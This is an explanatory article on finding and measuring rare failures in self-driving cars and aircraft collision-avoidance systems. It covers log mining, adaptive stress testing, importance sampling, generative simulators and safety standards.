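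Engineers can also look at how often new kinds of cases have turned up recently. If four appeared in the last 10 million miles, new kinds are appearing at roughly 0.4 per million miles, though a count that small is consistent with any rate from about 0.1 to 1. If none appeared, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3 per million miles.

A related calculation, the coupon collector's problem, gives the time needed to see every kind at least once. With K equally common kinds, it takes about

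K × (ln K + 0.58)

surprises on average. Fleet A would need about 29 million miles. Fleet B would need 1.2 trillion, or roughly five months of all the driving in the United States. If some kinds are rarer than others, seeing the last of them takes even longer. The coupon-collector formula also requires engineers to know K, which they don't, so Good–Turing is more useful in practice.

Both methods are reliable only if future driving resembles past driving. An estimate from dry Phoenix streets doesn't apply to snow in Denver, and a new software version may fail in new ways. The methods also count only the surprises that somebody noticed. If a car drives through a closed lane and nobody reviews the recording, the event isn't counted.

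The result also depends on how engineers sort the events. If they treat every closed lane as one kind, Waymo's 11 freeway entries in the autumn of 2026 are mostly repeats. If they separate them by cone layout, light and traffic, each could be a different kind, and the estimate of what remains unseen would rise sharply. The sensible test is whether one repair would fix both events, but engineers often can't know that until they try it. The estimate also measures how often new kinds of event appear, not how much harm they do, and ten unseen kinds that leave a car stranded may matter less than one that sends it into a crowd.

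### Why rare examples teach a network so little

Rare events are hard to learn from even when the training data include them. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, attribute this to how networks learn. At each training step, the algorithm calculates how each example in a batch would change the network's parameters, then applies the average change. If one example in a million shows a dangerous situation and each batch has 1,000 examples, 999 batches in 1,000 contain no dangerous situation.

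Liu and Feng prove that this average can be very noisy when dangerous examples are rare. Suppose ordinary examples push the parameters as hard as dangerous ones do, but in directions that cancel out over time, so they add noise and no information. If a share 10^(−r) of the data is dangerous, the variance of the average (a measure of its noise) is at least 10^r times what it would be if only the dangerous examples counted. For one dangerous example in a million, r is 6 and the variance is at least a million times larger. The training algorithm would need about a million times as much data to be equally precise.

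Ordinary driving teaches most driving networks to stay in a lane and follow other cars, so it is not pure noise for them. Liu and Feng say the condition needn't hold exactly, and the case they worked out in detail is a different task, training simulated cars to cause trouble for the vehicle under test. For a planner, the million is better read as an illustration than a measurement. Even so, they report that in perception for driving, common classes often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while the usual techniques for rebalancing data work at ratios below about a thousand.

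Liu and Feng disagree with Koopman about what makes the problem hard. Koopman is concerned about the number of kinds of rare event, but Liu and Feng say the shape of the distribution isn't essential, because even one kind can be too rare to learn from. A developer can face both problems, since fleet B's engineers would have only one example to train on for almost every kind they found. Learning also gets harder as a car gets safer, because it records fewer dangerous events.

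### Searching the recordings

Engineers can find more rare examples by searching driving logs, the stored sensor recordings from a fleet. Rahmani and colleagues distinguish searches run in the car from those run later. A search in the car can discard routine driving immediately, which saves storage. A later search can be more thorough, and engineers can repeat it when they think of something new to look for.

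The simplest searches use triggers, which are rules that flag a recording for review when, for example, the car brakes hard or swerves suddenly, or a safety driver takes over. A trigger can also be learned. Bolte, Bär and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving*, proposed a network that predicts the next video frame from the previous ones. A large difference between the predicted and the actual frame means that something unexpected happened. To avoid flagging irrelevant events, such as an aeroplane crossing the sky, their system also checks for a relevant object in a relevant place, such as a pedestrian near the car's path. It counts only people and vehicles as relevant, so it wouldn't flag standing water or a line of cones, which are also easy to predict from one frame to the next.

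Another method runs the driving software in the background while a person drives, and saves the moments when the software would have acted differently. Tesla calls this shadow mode, though Liu and Feng note that the published literature gives no details of it. With this method, nobody has to specify in advance what to look for. But it produces false alarms, since two good drivers may choose different speeds or lanes, and it misses any scene where the person and the software make the same mistake, such as driving at normal speed into water that looks shallow.

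Once engineers have one interesting scene, they can search for others like it. A network converts each scene into a list of numbers, and the search returns the scenes whose numbers are closest to those of the first. Newer systems can also search from a description in words. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes tools that combine reasoning about what a scene means with generated training scenes, although the paper is the company's account of its own product.

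A search for very rare scenes will probably return mostly false alarms, whatever the method. Suppose a company has a million clips, and 300 of them show an unusual scene. A trigger catches 90% of those and wrongly flags one in 1,000 ordinary clips. It returns 270 unusual clips and about 1,000 ordinary ones, so nearly four in five are false alarms. People have to sort the returned clips, and they never see the 30 unusual ones that the trigger missed.

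### Waymo's collection of rare scenes

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of a search for rare cases at Waymo. It describes a public dataset of 4,021 scenes, each 20 seconds long, with images from eight cameras and a record of the car's movement. The paper gives the total as about 12 hours, but 4,021 scenes of that length would last about 22. Engineers searched the recordings using rules based on labels already added by Waymo's software, such as the positions and paths of other road users. They also used Gemini, Google's language model, to look for particular unusual objects.

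To see how selective this was, the researchers ran the automated search on a recent set of logs:

| Stage | Miles | Share of all miles |
|---|---|---|
| All driving | 6,391,012 | 100% |
| After the automated search | 6,888 | 0.11% |
| After people reviewed the results | About 2,070 | 0.03% |

The reviewers kept only 30% of what the search had found. The last mileage follows from that percentage.

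Waymo describes these scenes as occurring with a frequency below 0.03%. The figure is the share of miles that contain any scene on a long list, which includes heavy traffic at junctions, groups of cyclists and cars cutting in. That is about one mile in 3,100, so someone who drives 12,000 miles a year on similar roads would cover about four such miles. An event that happens once in ten million miles is far rarer, and the 6.4 million miles in this test had slightly less than an even chance of containing one.

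The researchers also had Gemini rate the rarity of scenes in several datasets from 0 to 100, and Waymo's scored much higher than the others. These ratings are not independent, because Gemini had helped to choose some of the scenes. Scenes that a language model rates as rare also may not be difficult for a driving network.

In October 2025, the search criteria included flooded roads, route changes caused by construction closures, uniformed people directing traffic, and emergency vehicles blocking the road. Waymo's cars had trouble with all four in 2026, and three of these problems led to recalls. The company was already looking for such scenes in its logs, although the criteria don't show how many it found or whether it trained its robotaxis on them. Knowing about a type of scene, and even having recordings of it, evidently didn't ensure that the cars would handle it later.

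A small experiment in the same study suggests why. Training a model on the mined scenes raised its score on similar ones from 7.14 to 7.22 out of 10. Adding more cameras raised it to 7.30, and letting the model generate several paths raised it to 7.39. The modest gain from training is unsurprising, since the training set had only 2,037 scenes spread over many types.

The score is based on people's ratings of three possible paths in each scene. Raters took off two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and one for needless braking or inefficiency. A model gets the rating of the path it stays close to, and its score falls as it moves away, but never below 4. Even a model that turns right where all the rated paths turn left gets 4 points, which narrows the gap in scores between good and bad driving. But the ratings capture something that distance from the human driver's path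 misses. Among 19 submitted models, the two measures agreed only loosely, and one of the models closest to the driver's path had one of the lower ratings.

### Fifty-one low scores

Engineers can also search a log by replaying it in a simulator and picking out the scenes where a planner does badly. Before they built interPlan, Hallgarten and colleagues ran PDM-Closed, the best rule-based planner they had, on the ordinary scenes of Val14 and examined the 51 in which it scored below 60 out of 100.

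| What went wrong | Scenes |
|---|---|
| The simulation started the car off the road or too close to an obstacle | 13 |
| An object suddenly appeared in front of the car | 7 |
| Simulated drivers behaved unrealistically, for example by running a red light | 8 |
| The planner made a basic error | 13 |
| The car hit a pedestrian | 6 |
| The car collided while merging | 4 |

The simulator failed outright in 20 of the 51 scenes, and in eight more the other drivers were at fault. The 13 basic errors included getting stuck at a stop line and running slightly off the road in a tight turn. Engineers would want to fix these faults, but the scenes were routine.

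That leaves ten collisions, and even those are doubtful. The simulated pedestrians repeated their recorded movements without reacting, so they could walk into a car that was somewhere the original car hadn't been. In the merging scenes, the other drivers ignored vehicles in the next lane even where the two lanes were about to join. Hallgarten and colleagues then searched the scenes tagged as lane changes with scores below 90 for any that required negotiation with other drivers, and found none. The low scores came from slow or uncomfortable driving, or from the car getting stuck in a pick-up zone.

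The audit covers one planner and one simulator, and a better simulator would produce fewer false cases. But if a developer had added all 51 scenes to a training set as "hard cases," more than half would have trained the planner to cope with faults in the simulation.

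## Searching for failures in simulation and on test tracks

The only rare events in a driving log are those that have already happened. In a simulator, developers can create rare events, and a program can search for the ones that cause a failure. The falsification of TaxiNet was a search like this, over conditions such as the time of day and the aircraft's starting position. Many failures instead depend on a sequence of events, such as a pedestrian hesitating and then stepping out just as the sensors misjudge the distance. If ten different things can happen each second, a 20-second scene has 10²⁰ possible sequences, far too many to try.

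A search can also find failures too easily, for example by making an oncoming car swerve into the lane so late that no driver could avoid a crash. Engineers learn more from failures that are reasonably likely to happen.

### The likeliest way to fail

Adaptive stress testing treats the search for failures as a game against the system under test. At each step, the search program selects a disturbance, such as a sensor error or another pilot's turn, then the simulator moves forward and the system responds. The program uses reinforcement learning to find the sequences of disturbances that earn the highest reward, and it doesn't need access to the system's internal workings.

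Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, give a general reward that in its simplest form is

total reward = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ − penalty,

where each p is the probability of that disturbance in ordinary operation. The penalty is zero if the run ends in a failure. Otherwise it is a very large number, plus an amount that grows with the distance by which the system escaped. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the failure with the highest reward is also the most probable one.

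In one of their examples, a car is 35 metres from a crosswalk and travelling at 11.2 m/s, while a pedestrian starts 2 metres away and walks at 1 m/s. Without braking, the car would arrive in about three seconds. Suppose the program selects one disturbance per second, three in total. The probabilities and outcomes below are invented. In any second, everything is normal with probability 0.9, something slightly odd happens, such as a pause or a small sensor error, with probability 0.09, and the pedestrian suddenly sprints with probability 0.01. The penalty for a run without a collision is 100,000 plus 10,000 for each metre between car and pedestrian.

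| Disturbances selected | Probability | Outcome | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, normal, normal | 0.73 | Car stops 4 m away | About −140,000 |
| Pause, normal, normal | 0.073 | Car misses by 1 m | About −110,000 |
| Sprint, sprint, sprint | 0.000001 | Collision | −13.8 |
| Normal, pause, small sensor error | 0.0073 | Collision | −4.9 |

The second run doesn't produce a collision, but it gets a better reward, which leads the program to explore pauses further. The third run produces a collision, but a very unlikely one. The program keeps searching and finds the fourth, which is about 7,000 times as probable.

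Even if the program finds the most probable failure in a scene, the total risk could be much higher than the probability of that one sequence, because thousands of slightly less likely sequences could add up. The program may also get stuck on a fairly likely failure and miss a more likely one. As Koren and colleagues acknowledge, the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scene.

### Near-collisions between simulated aircraft

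Researchers developed adaptive stress testing on ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb, descend or hold their course. In 2018, an aviation standards body accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS, the system then in use. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) searched ACAS X prototypes for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

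The American aviation regulator supplied ACAS X as compiled software, so the researchers could not see its internal state or reset it to an earlier moment. Their program therefore selected seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random-number generator. The same seeds always produce the same encounter, so the program could return to a promising moment by replaying the seeds that led to it. It built a tree of seed sequences and used most of its runs to explore the branches with the best rewards, while still trying some new ones.

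The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Given the same computing time, random simulation found none in the two-aircraft encounters. The encounters started from positions likely to lead to a conflict, and the program then selected the pilots' manoeuvres, so these figures aren't accident rates. Nobody knows whether a near-collision was possible in the other 82 two-aircraft encounters.

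Timing caused several of the failures. In one, ACAS X instructed a pilot to climb away from an aircraft below. The simulated pilots took five seconds to respond to a first instruction, and in that time the two aircraft crossed in altitude. The pilot then began to climb towards the other aircraft. ACAS X reversed its instruction, but the pilot's next delay left too little time to avoid the other aircraft.

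The search exposed a problem in how three aircraft coordinate. Each pair exchanges messages to decide which aircraft climbs and which descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from the other two normally stays level while they fly around it. In some failures, all three received conflicting messages, and none gained any vertical distance from the others. The developers confirmed that they knew about the problem and were already working on it.

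Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS on the same seeds to find encounters in which one system failed and the other did not. They searched 2,700 encounters for failures of ACAS X alone and 2,700 for failures of TCAS alone, and kept the ten best sequences from each search.

| System with the near-collision | Failing sequences | Encounters they came from |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X only | 28 | 10 |
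| TCAS only | 39 | 22 |

To avoid needless warnings, ACAS X often alerts later than TCAS, which can leave too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. In large sets of simulated encounters, it still had 17 to 54% fewer near-collisions than TCAS.

A car company could compare two releases of its software in the same way. The comparison is meant to catch changes like Waymo's August 2025 release, which made some cars drive past stopped school buses. To catch that change, the simulator would have to include stopped school buses, and someone would have to define driving past one as a failure.

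### Between the dashes of a centreline

*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) applied the method to a learned controller that steers a simulated Cessna along a taxiway. In 400 ordinary runs, the aircraft was never much more than a metre from the centreline after 20 seconds.

They then let the search alter the camera images slightly. The network reduces each image to 128 pixels, but even that leaves too many possible changes to search once a second. A separate verification program therefore calculated which small change would shift the steering the most. The stress-testing program only had to set the strength of the change and whether it pushed the steering left or right.

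The search found no way to push the aircraft off the taxiway by changing each pixel's brightness by up to 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. With changes of 0.028, the aircraft left the taxiway after 26 seconds. At 0.04, a steady push to the left was enough. At 0.035, a steady push was not enough, but pushing right and then sharply left made the aircraft swing across the centreline and off the far side. Random changes of the same size did far less. Even when the researchers picked the most disruptive of 5,000 random changes for each image, the aircraft stayed within 5 metres of the centreline, half the distance that counted as a failure.

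The images showed that the aircraft had crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes, where the network was easiest to mislead. To check this, Julian and colleagues repeated the same strategy from different starting points. Only the aircraft that crossed in a gap reached the edge of the taxiway.

Real taxiways have these gaps, so developers can act on this result. The disturbances are less realistic. Julian and colleagues treated small changes as more likely than large ones, but puddles and skid marks don't produce the worst possible pattern across 128 pixels every second. The "most likely failure" here is closer to the weakest deliberate attack that works.

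### Training on the dangerous moments

A list of failures doesn't give a crash rate. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) describes simulated traffic designed to challenge a car often and still yield the crash rate the car would have among ordinary drivers.

They trained the surrounding vehicles by reinforcement learning. This approach runs into the rarity problem Liu and Feng describe, because few of the vehicles' moves affect whether the tested car crashes. Dense reinforcement learning discards the moments when the surrounding vehicles' choices don't affect the chance of a crash, and joins the remaining moments as if they had followed one another.

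In one simulated crash, a vehicle cut in front of the tested car and forced it to brake. This let a second vehicle change lanes 2.8 seconds later, and the tested car crashed. The simulator updates ten times a second, so 28 uneventful steps lay between the cut-in and the lane change. Ordinary reinforcement learning has to pass the credit for the crash back through all 28 steps, whereas the dense method passes it directly from the lane change to the cut-in.

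When the researchers used the method to control the eight vehicles nearest the tested car, it discarded 80.5% of the drives completely and 99.3% of all steps. Traffic trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while traffic trained on all the data made no progress.

In theory, discarding so much data doesn't distort the learning. If no choice at a given moment affects the outcome, that moment adds nothing to the learning signal on average, so removing it reduces noise without changing the average. In practice, someone has to decide which moments matter, and Feng and colleagues did so by estimating the chance of a crash over a short period, such as the next second, with an approximate measure. A danger that builds too slowly to raise this estimate could be left out of the training data.

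### Turning staged crashes into a crash rate

To measure a car's safety, Feng and colleagues had the surrounding vehicles drive like the people in large recordings of real traffic. At selected moments, one vehicle made a hostile manoeuvre with a probability that the network had learned. (A forerunner, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, also made only sparse changes to ordinary traffic.) The tested car crashes far more often in such traffic, so each crash has to count for less. Its weight is

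weight = probability of the sequence in ordinary traffic / its probability in the test traffic.

This technique is called importance sampling. Suppose a driver cuts in dangerously in one of every 10,000 encounters in ordinary traffic, and the tested car crashes in a tenth of those cases and in no others. The true crash rate is then one in 100,000 encounters.

Now make the test traffic cut in half the time. In 1,000 tests, there are about 500 cut-ins and 50 crashes, a raw crash rate of 5%. Each crash gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the corrected rate is

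50 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000, which is correct. Ordinary traffic would need about 5 million encounters to produce 50 crashes.

The correction fails if the test traffic never does something that causes crashes on the road. Suppose drivers also brake without warning in one encounter out of 10,000, and the car hits them in a fifth of those cases, so the true crash rate is three in 100,000. If the test traffic never brakes that way, the estimate stays at one in 100,000 however many tests the researchers run. The estimate is also wrong if the figures for ordinary traffic are wrong. If real drivers cut in five times as often as in the recordings, the part of the estimate that comes from cut-ins is a fifth of what it should be.

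Feng and colleagues found that training could cause this kind of underestimate. When the traffic learned only from drives it controlled, it could stop trying manoeuvres whose crashes were hard to evaluate, which made the measured crash rate too low. The researchers solved this by collecting training data with a fixed strategy that made a hostile manoeuvre 1% of the time at moments when one could matter.

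In simulation, the hostile traffic needed far fewer tests than ordinary traffic to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%:

| Simulated drive | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests in hostile traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |

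On the two-lane highway, the car crashed in about one test in 300 in the hostile traffic, compared with one in 6 million in the ordinary traffic. After weighting, the crash rates and the mix of crash types agreed within the precision of the experiment. The speed-up excludes the computing needed to train the hostile traffic on 500 processor cores. That training is easier to justify if developers can reuse the traffic. Without retraining, the same traffic also sped up tests of a second driving model by a factor of about 1,000.

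### A real car among virtual ones

Feng and colleagues then tested a real car, a Lincoln sedan running the open-source driving software Autoware, on a 4-kilometre highway loop and an urban test track, both in Michigan. The other vehicles existed only in a simulator, which tracked the real car's position and moved the virtual traffic around it. This allowed repeated virtual crashes without the car physically hitting anything.

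The estimate reached the required precision after about 156 tests on the highway loop and 117 on the urban track. Ordinary traffic would have needed more than 20 million tests at each site, over 100,000 times as many. This speed-up was much larger than in the simulations, but the traffic was also simpler. With the full traffic model, even the accelerated method would have needed thousands of laps, too many for a university group. The researchers instead used simplified rules for how cars follow each other and change lanes, so the measured crash rates apply only to that simplified traffic.

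The car also didn't have to see anything, because it received the positions of the virtual vehicles by radio and its own from high-precision satellite navigation. The trial tested how the planner and controls responded to other vehicles, with real steering, brakes and communication delays, but it could not have revealed a failure to recognise smoke, a school bus or a line of cones.

Feng and colleagues note that their method covers moving vehicles and road shape, and that other conditions, such as weather, would need their own data.

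### Streets made to order

A simulator that tests perception has to produce what the sensors would record. Older simulators replay or rearrange recorded drives. A Waymo spokeswoman quoted by TTNews said the road data a company collects limits these simulators. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, a simulator that generates the data instead. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that creates virtual environments from written descriptions.

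The simulator produces matching camera images and lidar readings. According to Waymo's post, engineers can change a scene by writing a prompt, altering how a car drives, or rearranging the layout. In one demonstration, the simulation follows a real event, then switches to generated images as the Waymo avoids a vehicle travelling the wrong way. Replaying the recording couldn't do this, because the recorded images no longer fit once the car takes a different path.

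Digital Today lists extreme weather among the rare events that the simulator can create. Two months after the announcement, a Waymo car drove into floodwater in Texas. The company may not have simulated that kind of flood, or may have simulated it without changing how its cars respond. A simulated scene helps only if someone generates it, notices the failure and fixes it.

Academic researchers publish more detail about how their systems work. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner, 2022) presents a structured vocabulary for describing rare scenes, which software converts into files that a simulator can run. The vocabulary covers vehicles, people, actions, triggers and weather, and designers can add any object for which they have a 3D model. But its weather settings are limited to fog, precipitation and the position of the sun. To test a flooded underpass, a designer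 would have to think of the scene and build it.

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, use a language model to choose what simulated road users do. They give the model a role, such as a person retrieving an object from the road or a driver responding to others. Every two seconds it chooses that person's next action, which the simulator turns into movement. The researchers created more than 230 scenes from over 50 types of situation and tested planners trained only on ordinary driving. On the scenes that mainly test collision avoidance, the best planner scored 0.65 out of 1. UrbanDriver, which also did badly on interPlan, scored 0.24.

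In those scenes, the pedestrians repeat movements that the language model produced earlier, so they can't respond to the planner being tested. Running the language model live took about 15 hours for a smaller group of scenes, while the collision scenes took an hour and a half. Gu and colleagues used live simulation for situations that depend on a response, such as obeying a police officer or deciding whether to honk. Adding a language model to a simple rule-based planner raised the planner's score in these situations from 0.35 to 0.39. Letting that model also stop the car led to fewer broken rules, but the car got stuck so often that the score fell to 0.31.

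### Keeping hostile traffic believable

A program that earns rewards for causing crashes tends towards absurd attacks. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) keeps it close to normal traffic by making each manoeuvre's new probability proportional to

ordinary probability × e^(−score/τ),

where the score is how well the tested car does against that manoeuvre, and τ sets how far the traffic may depart from normal. A small invented example shows how much depends on τ:

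| Manoeuvre | Ordinary traffic | Tested car's score | Hostile traffic, τ = 2 | Hostile traffic, τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal merge | 90% | 10 | 30% | Almost 0% |
| Close cut-in | 9.9% | 4 | 65% | 3% |
| Head-on swerve | 0.1% | 0 | 5% | 97% |

With τ at 2, the tested car mostly practises against close cut-ins, which it can learn to handle. With τ at 0.5, it faces almost only head-on swerves and may learn little more than to stay off the road. The score covers progress and staying on the road as well as collisions, so the search can also find manoeuvres that force a car off the road without touching it.

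This formula limits how unusual the traffic becomes, but like adaptive stress testing, it relies on the ordinary probabilities being right. Someone still has to compare the simulated traffic with real traffic.

### Checking simulated traffic against real traffic

The most demanding check of simulated drivers is whether they crash as often as real ones. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* compared the two at one roundabout. Real drivers there crashed once every 8,300 kilometres, and simulated drivers once every 8,000. The types and severity of the simulated crashes were also similar to those in five years of police reports. This is impressive because a simulator can reproduce normal speeds and distances and still get rare mistakes wrong. But the comparison covers only one roundabout, and police reports leave out many minor crashes. The match also doesn't show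 that simulated drivers would respond realistically to a robotaxi that stops where no person would.

Gu and colleagues first tested whether the simulated people did what their roles required, such as picking up a parcel or moving a cone. In ten types of scene with clear criteria for success, the simulated people succeeded 89% of the time with the largest language model and 65% with the smallest.

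They also compared the pedestrians' movements with real recordings. Acceleration was almost identical, at 2.9 and 3.0 m/s², but the simulated pedestrians moved at 2.0 m/s on average and the real ones at 1.0 m/s. A car has half as long to respond to a pedestrian who moves twice as fast, so some of the collisions in these scenes may be artifacts of the simulation. The pedestrians' roles could explain part of the difference, since a person chasing an object hurries.

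A driving network may react to details that people don't notice, so it isn't enough for generated camera and lidar data to look realistic, or for Waymo to describe its own as "hyper-realistic." A better check would be to recreate real drives in the simulator and compare the software's outputs, moment by moment, on the real and generated data. But this check requires a real recording, and the simulator is most useful for scenes that have none.

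According to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026), the generated worlds are also meant for training. Training and testing a network in the same simulator makes the simulator's errors harder to detect. If generated floodwater always has a visible edge, a network can learn to look for that edge, pass every simulated test and still drive into real floodwater without one.

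### Missing failures and invented ones

The main objection to all these methods is that a simulator can reveal only failures its designers made possible. The ACAS X search assumed sensors without noise and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay, so it could not find a near-collision caused by a faulty altitude reading or a pilot who ignored the instruction. Running more simulations only narrows the margin of error around the simulator's crash rate, which may be far from the rate on the road.

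Simulators also produce failures that are impossible or very unlikely in reality. Some of the ACAS X near-collisions involved a pilot who suddenly climbed or dived towards a passing aircraft. Lee and colleagues point out that their simulator left out the earlier warning that real pilots get about nearby traffic, so such cases are even rarer in real flight than in the simulator. Making the system react earlier to prevent them could make it worse, because it would issue more needless alerts in ordinary flight.

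Defenders of simulation reply that a detailed simulator includes conditions its users never listed. The TaxiNet search, for example, exposed the effect of the aircraft's shadow, which nobody had listed. Generative models include even more unlisted conditions because they have learned from far more video than any one company's cars could record. But nobody can say exactly which situations such a model includes, or which of its details are wrong.

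An unrealistic disturbance can also expose a real weakness, as the pixel changes did with the gaps between dashes. Developers can check a suspicious failure outside the simulator by staging it on a test track or looking for similar moments in their logs. These checks work well for simulated failures that could not happen in reality, because someone can examine each one. Real failures that the simulator misses are harder to handle because developers have no example to check.

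One partial solution is to choose test cases from real driving. Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, select recorded cases that represent ordinary driving and cover the high-risk extremes. Recordings contain events that no designer thought of, but they are limited to what has already happened.

Developers could also test the simulator on known failures. Waymo's list from 2025 and 2026 includes the stopped school buses, the hidden police officer and the rolling roadblock. Waymo could give a search program the old software and a general description of each setting, then count how many of the failures the program finds by itself. A result of 15 out of 20 would roughly indicate how much the simulator leaves out, although failures nobody has met yet may well be harder to find.

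### What standards and regulators ask for

The safety standard ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers must make the known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe, search for unknown ones, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable under criteria that they set and justify themselves. Stress testing can turn an unknown hazardous scenario into a known one. But when a search stops finding failures, that is weak evidence that few remain, unless developers can show that the simulator covers the conditions on the road.

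UL 4600, an American standard whose drafting Koopman led, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. It doesn't prescribe particular tests or a minimum mileage, but a developer who relies on simulation has to justify trusting the simulator. Because unknown situations will continue to arise after release, the standard also requires developers to monitor for data that would show a claim is false. For example, if the safety case claims that cars stay stopped for school buses, each illegal pass is evidence against that claim, and the developer has to find out which part of the argument was wrong.

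Neither standard is mandatory for robotaxis in the United States. Bogdoll and colleagues note that Germany's law on driverless vehicles, by contrast, requires developers to demonstrate safety with a catalogue of test scenarios. A catalogue makes vehicles easier to compare, but it can include only situations its writers know about, and developers can prepare for those situations, as RAD's engineers did for interPlan.

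An expert group of WP.29, the United Nations forum that writes international vehicle rules, approved a draft regulation for automated driving systems in January 2026 and sent it to the forum for a vote in June. The draft requires a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and tests on tracks and public roads. A manufacturer may use simulation results if it shows that the simulator is credible for that purpose. It must also monitor its vehicles in service and report safety problems to the authorities.

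An earlier UN rule, Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, guards against systems tuned to a single version of a test by letting the testers choose the exact parameters. A manufacturer knows that another car will cut in, but not at what distance or speed. The tests would still miss a rolling roadblock unless someone had thought to include one.
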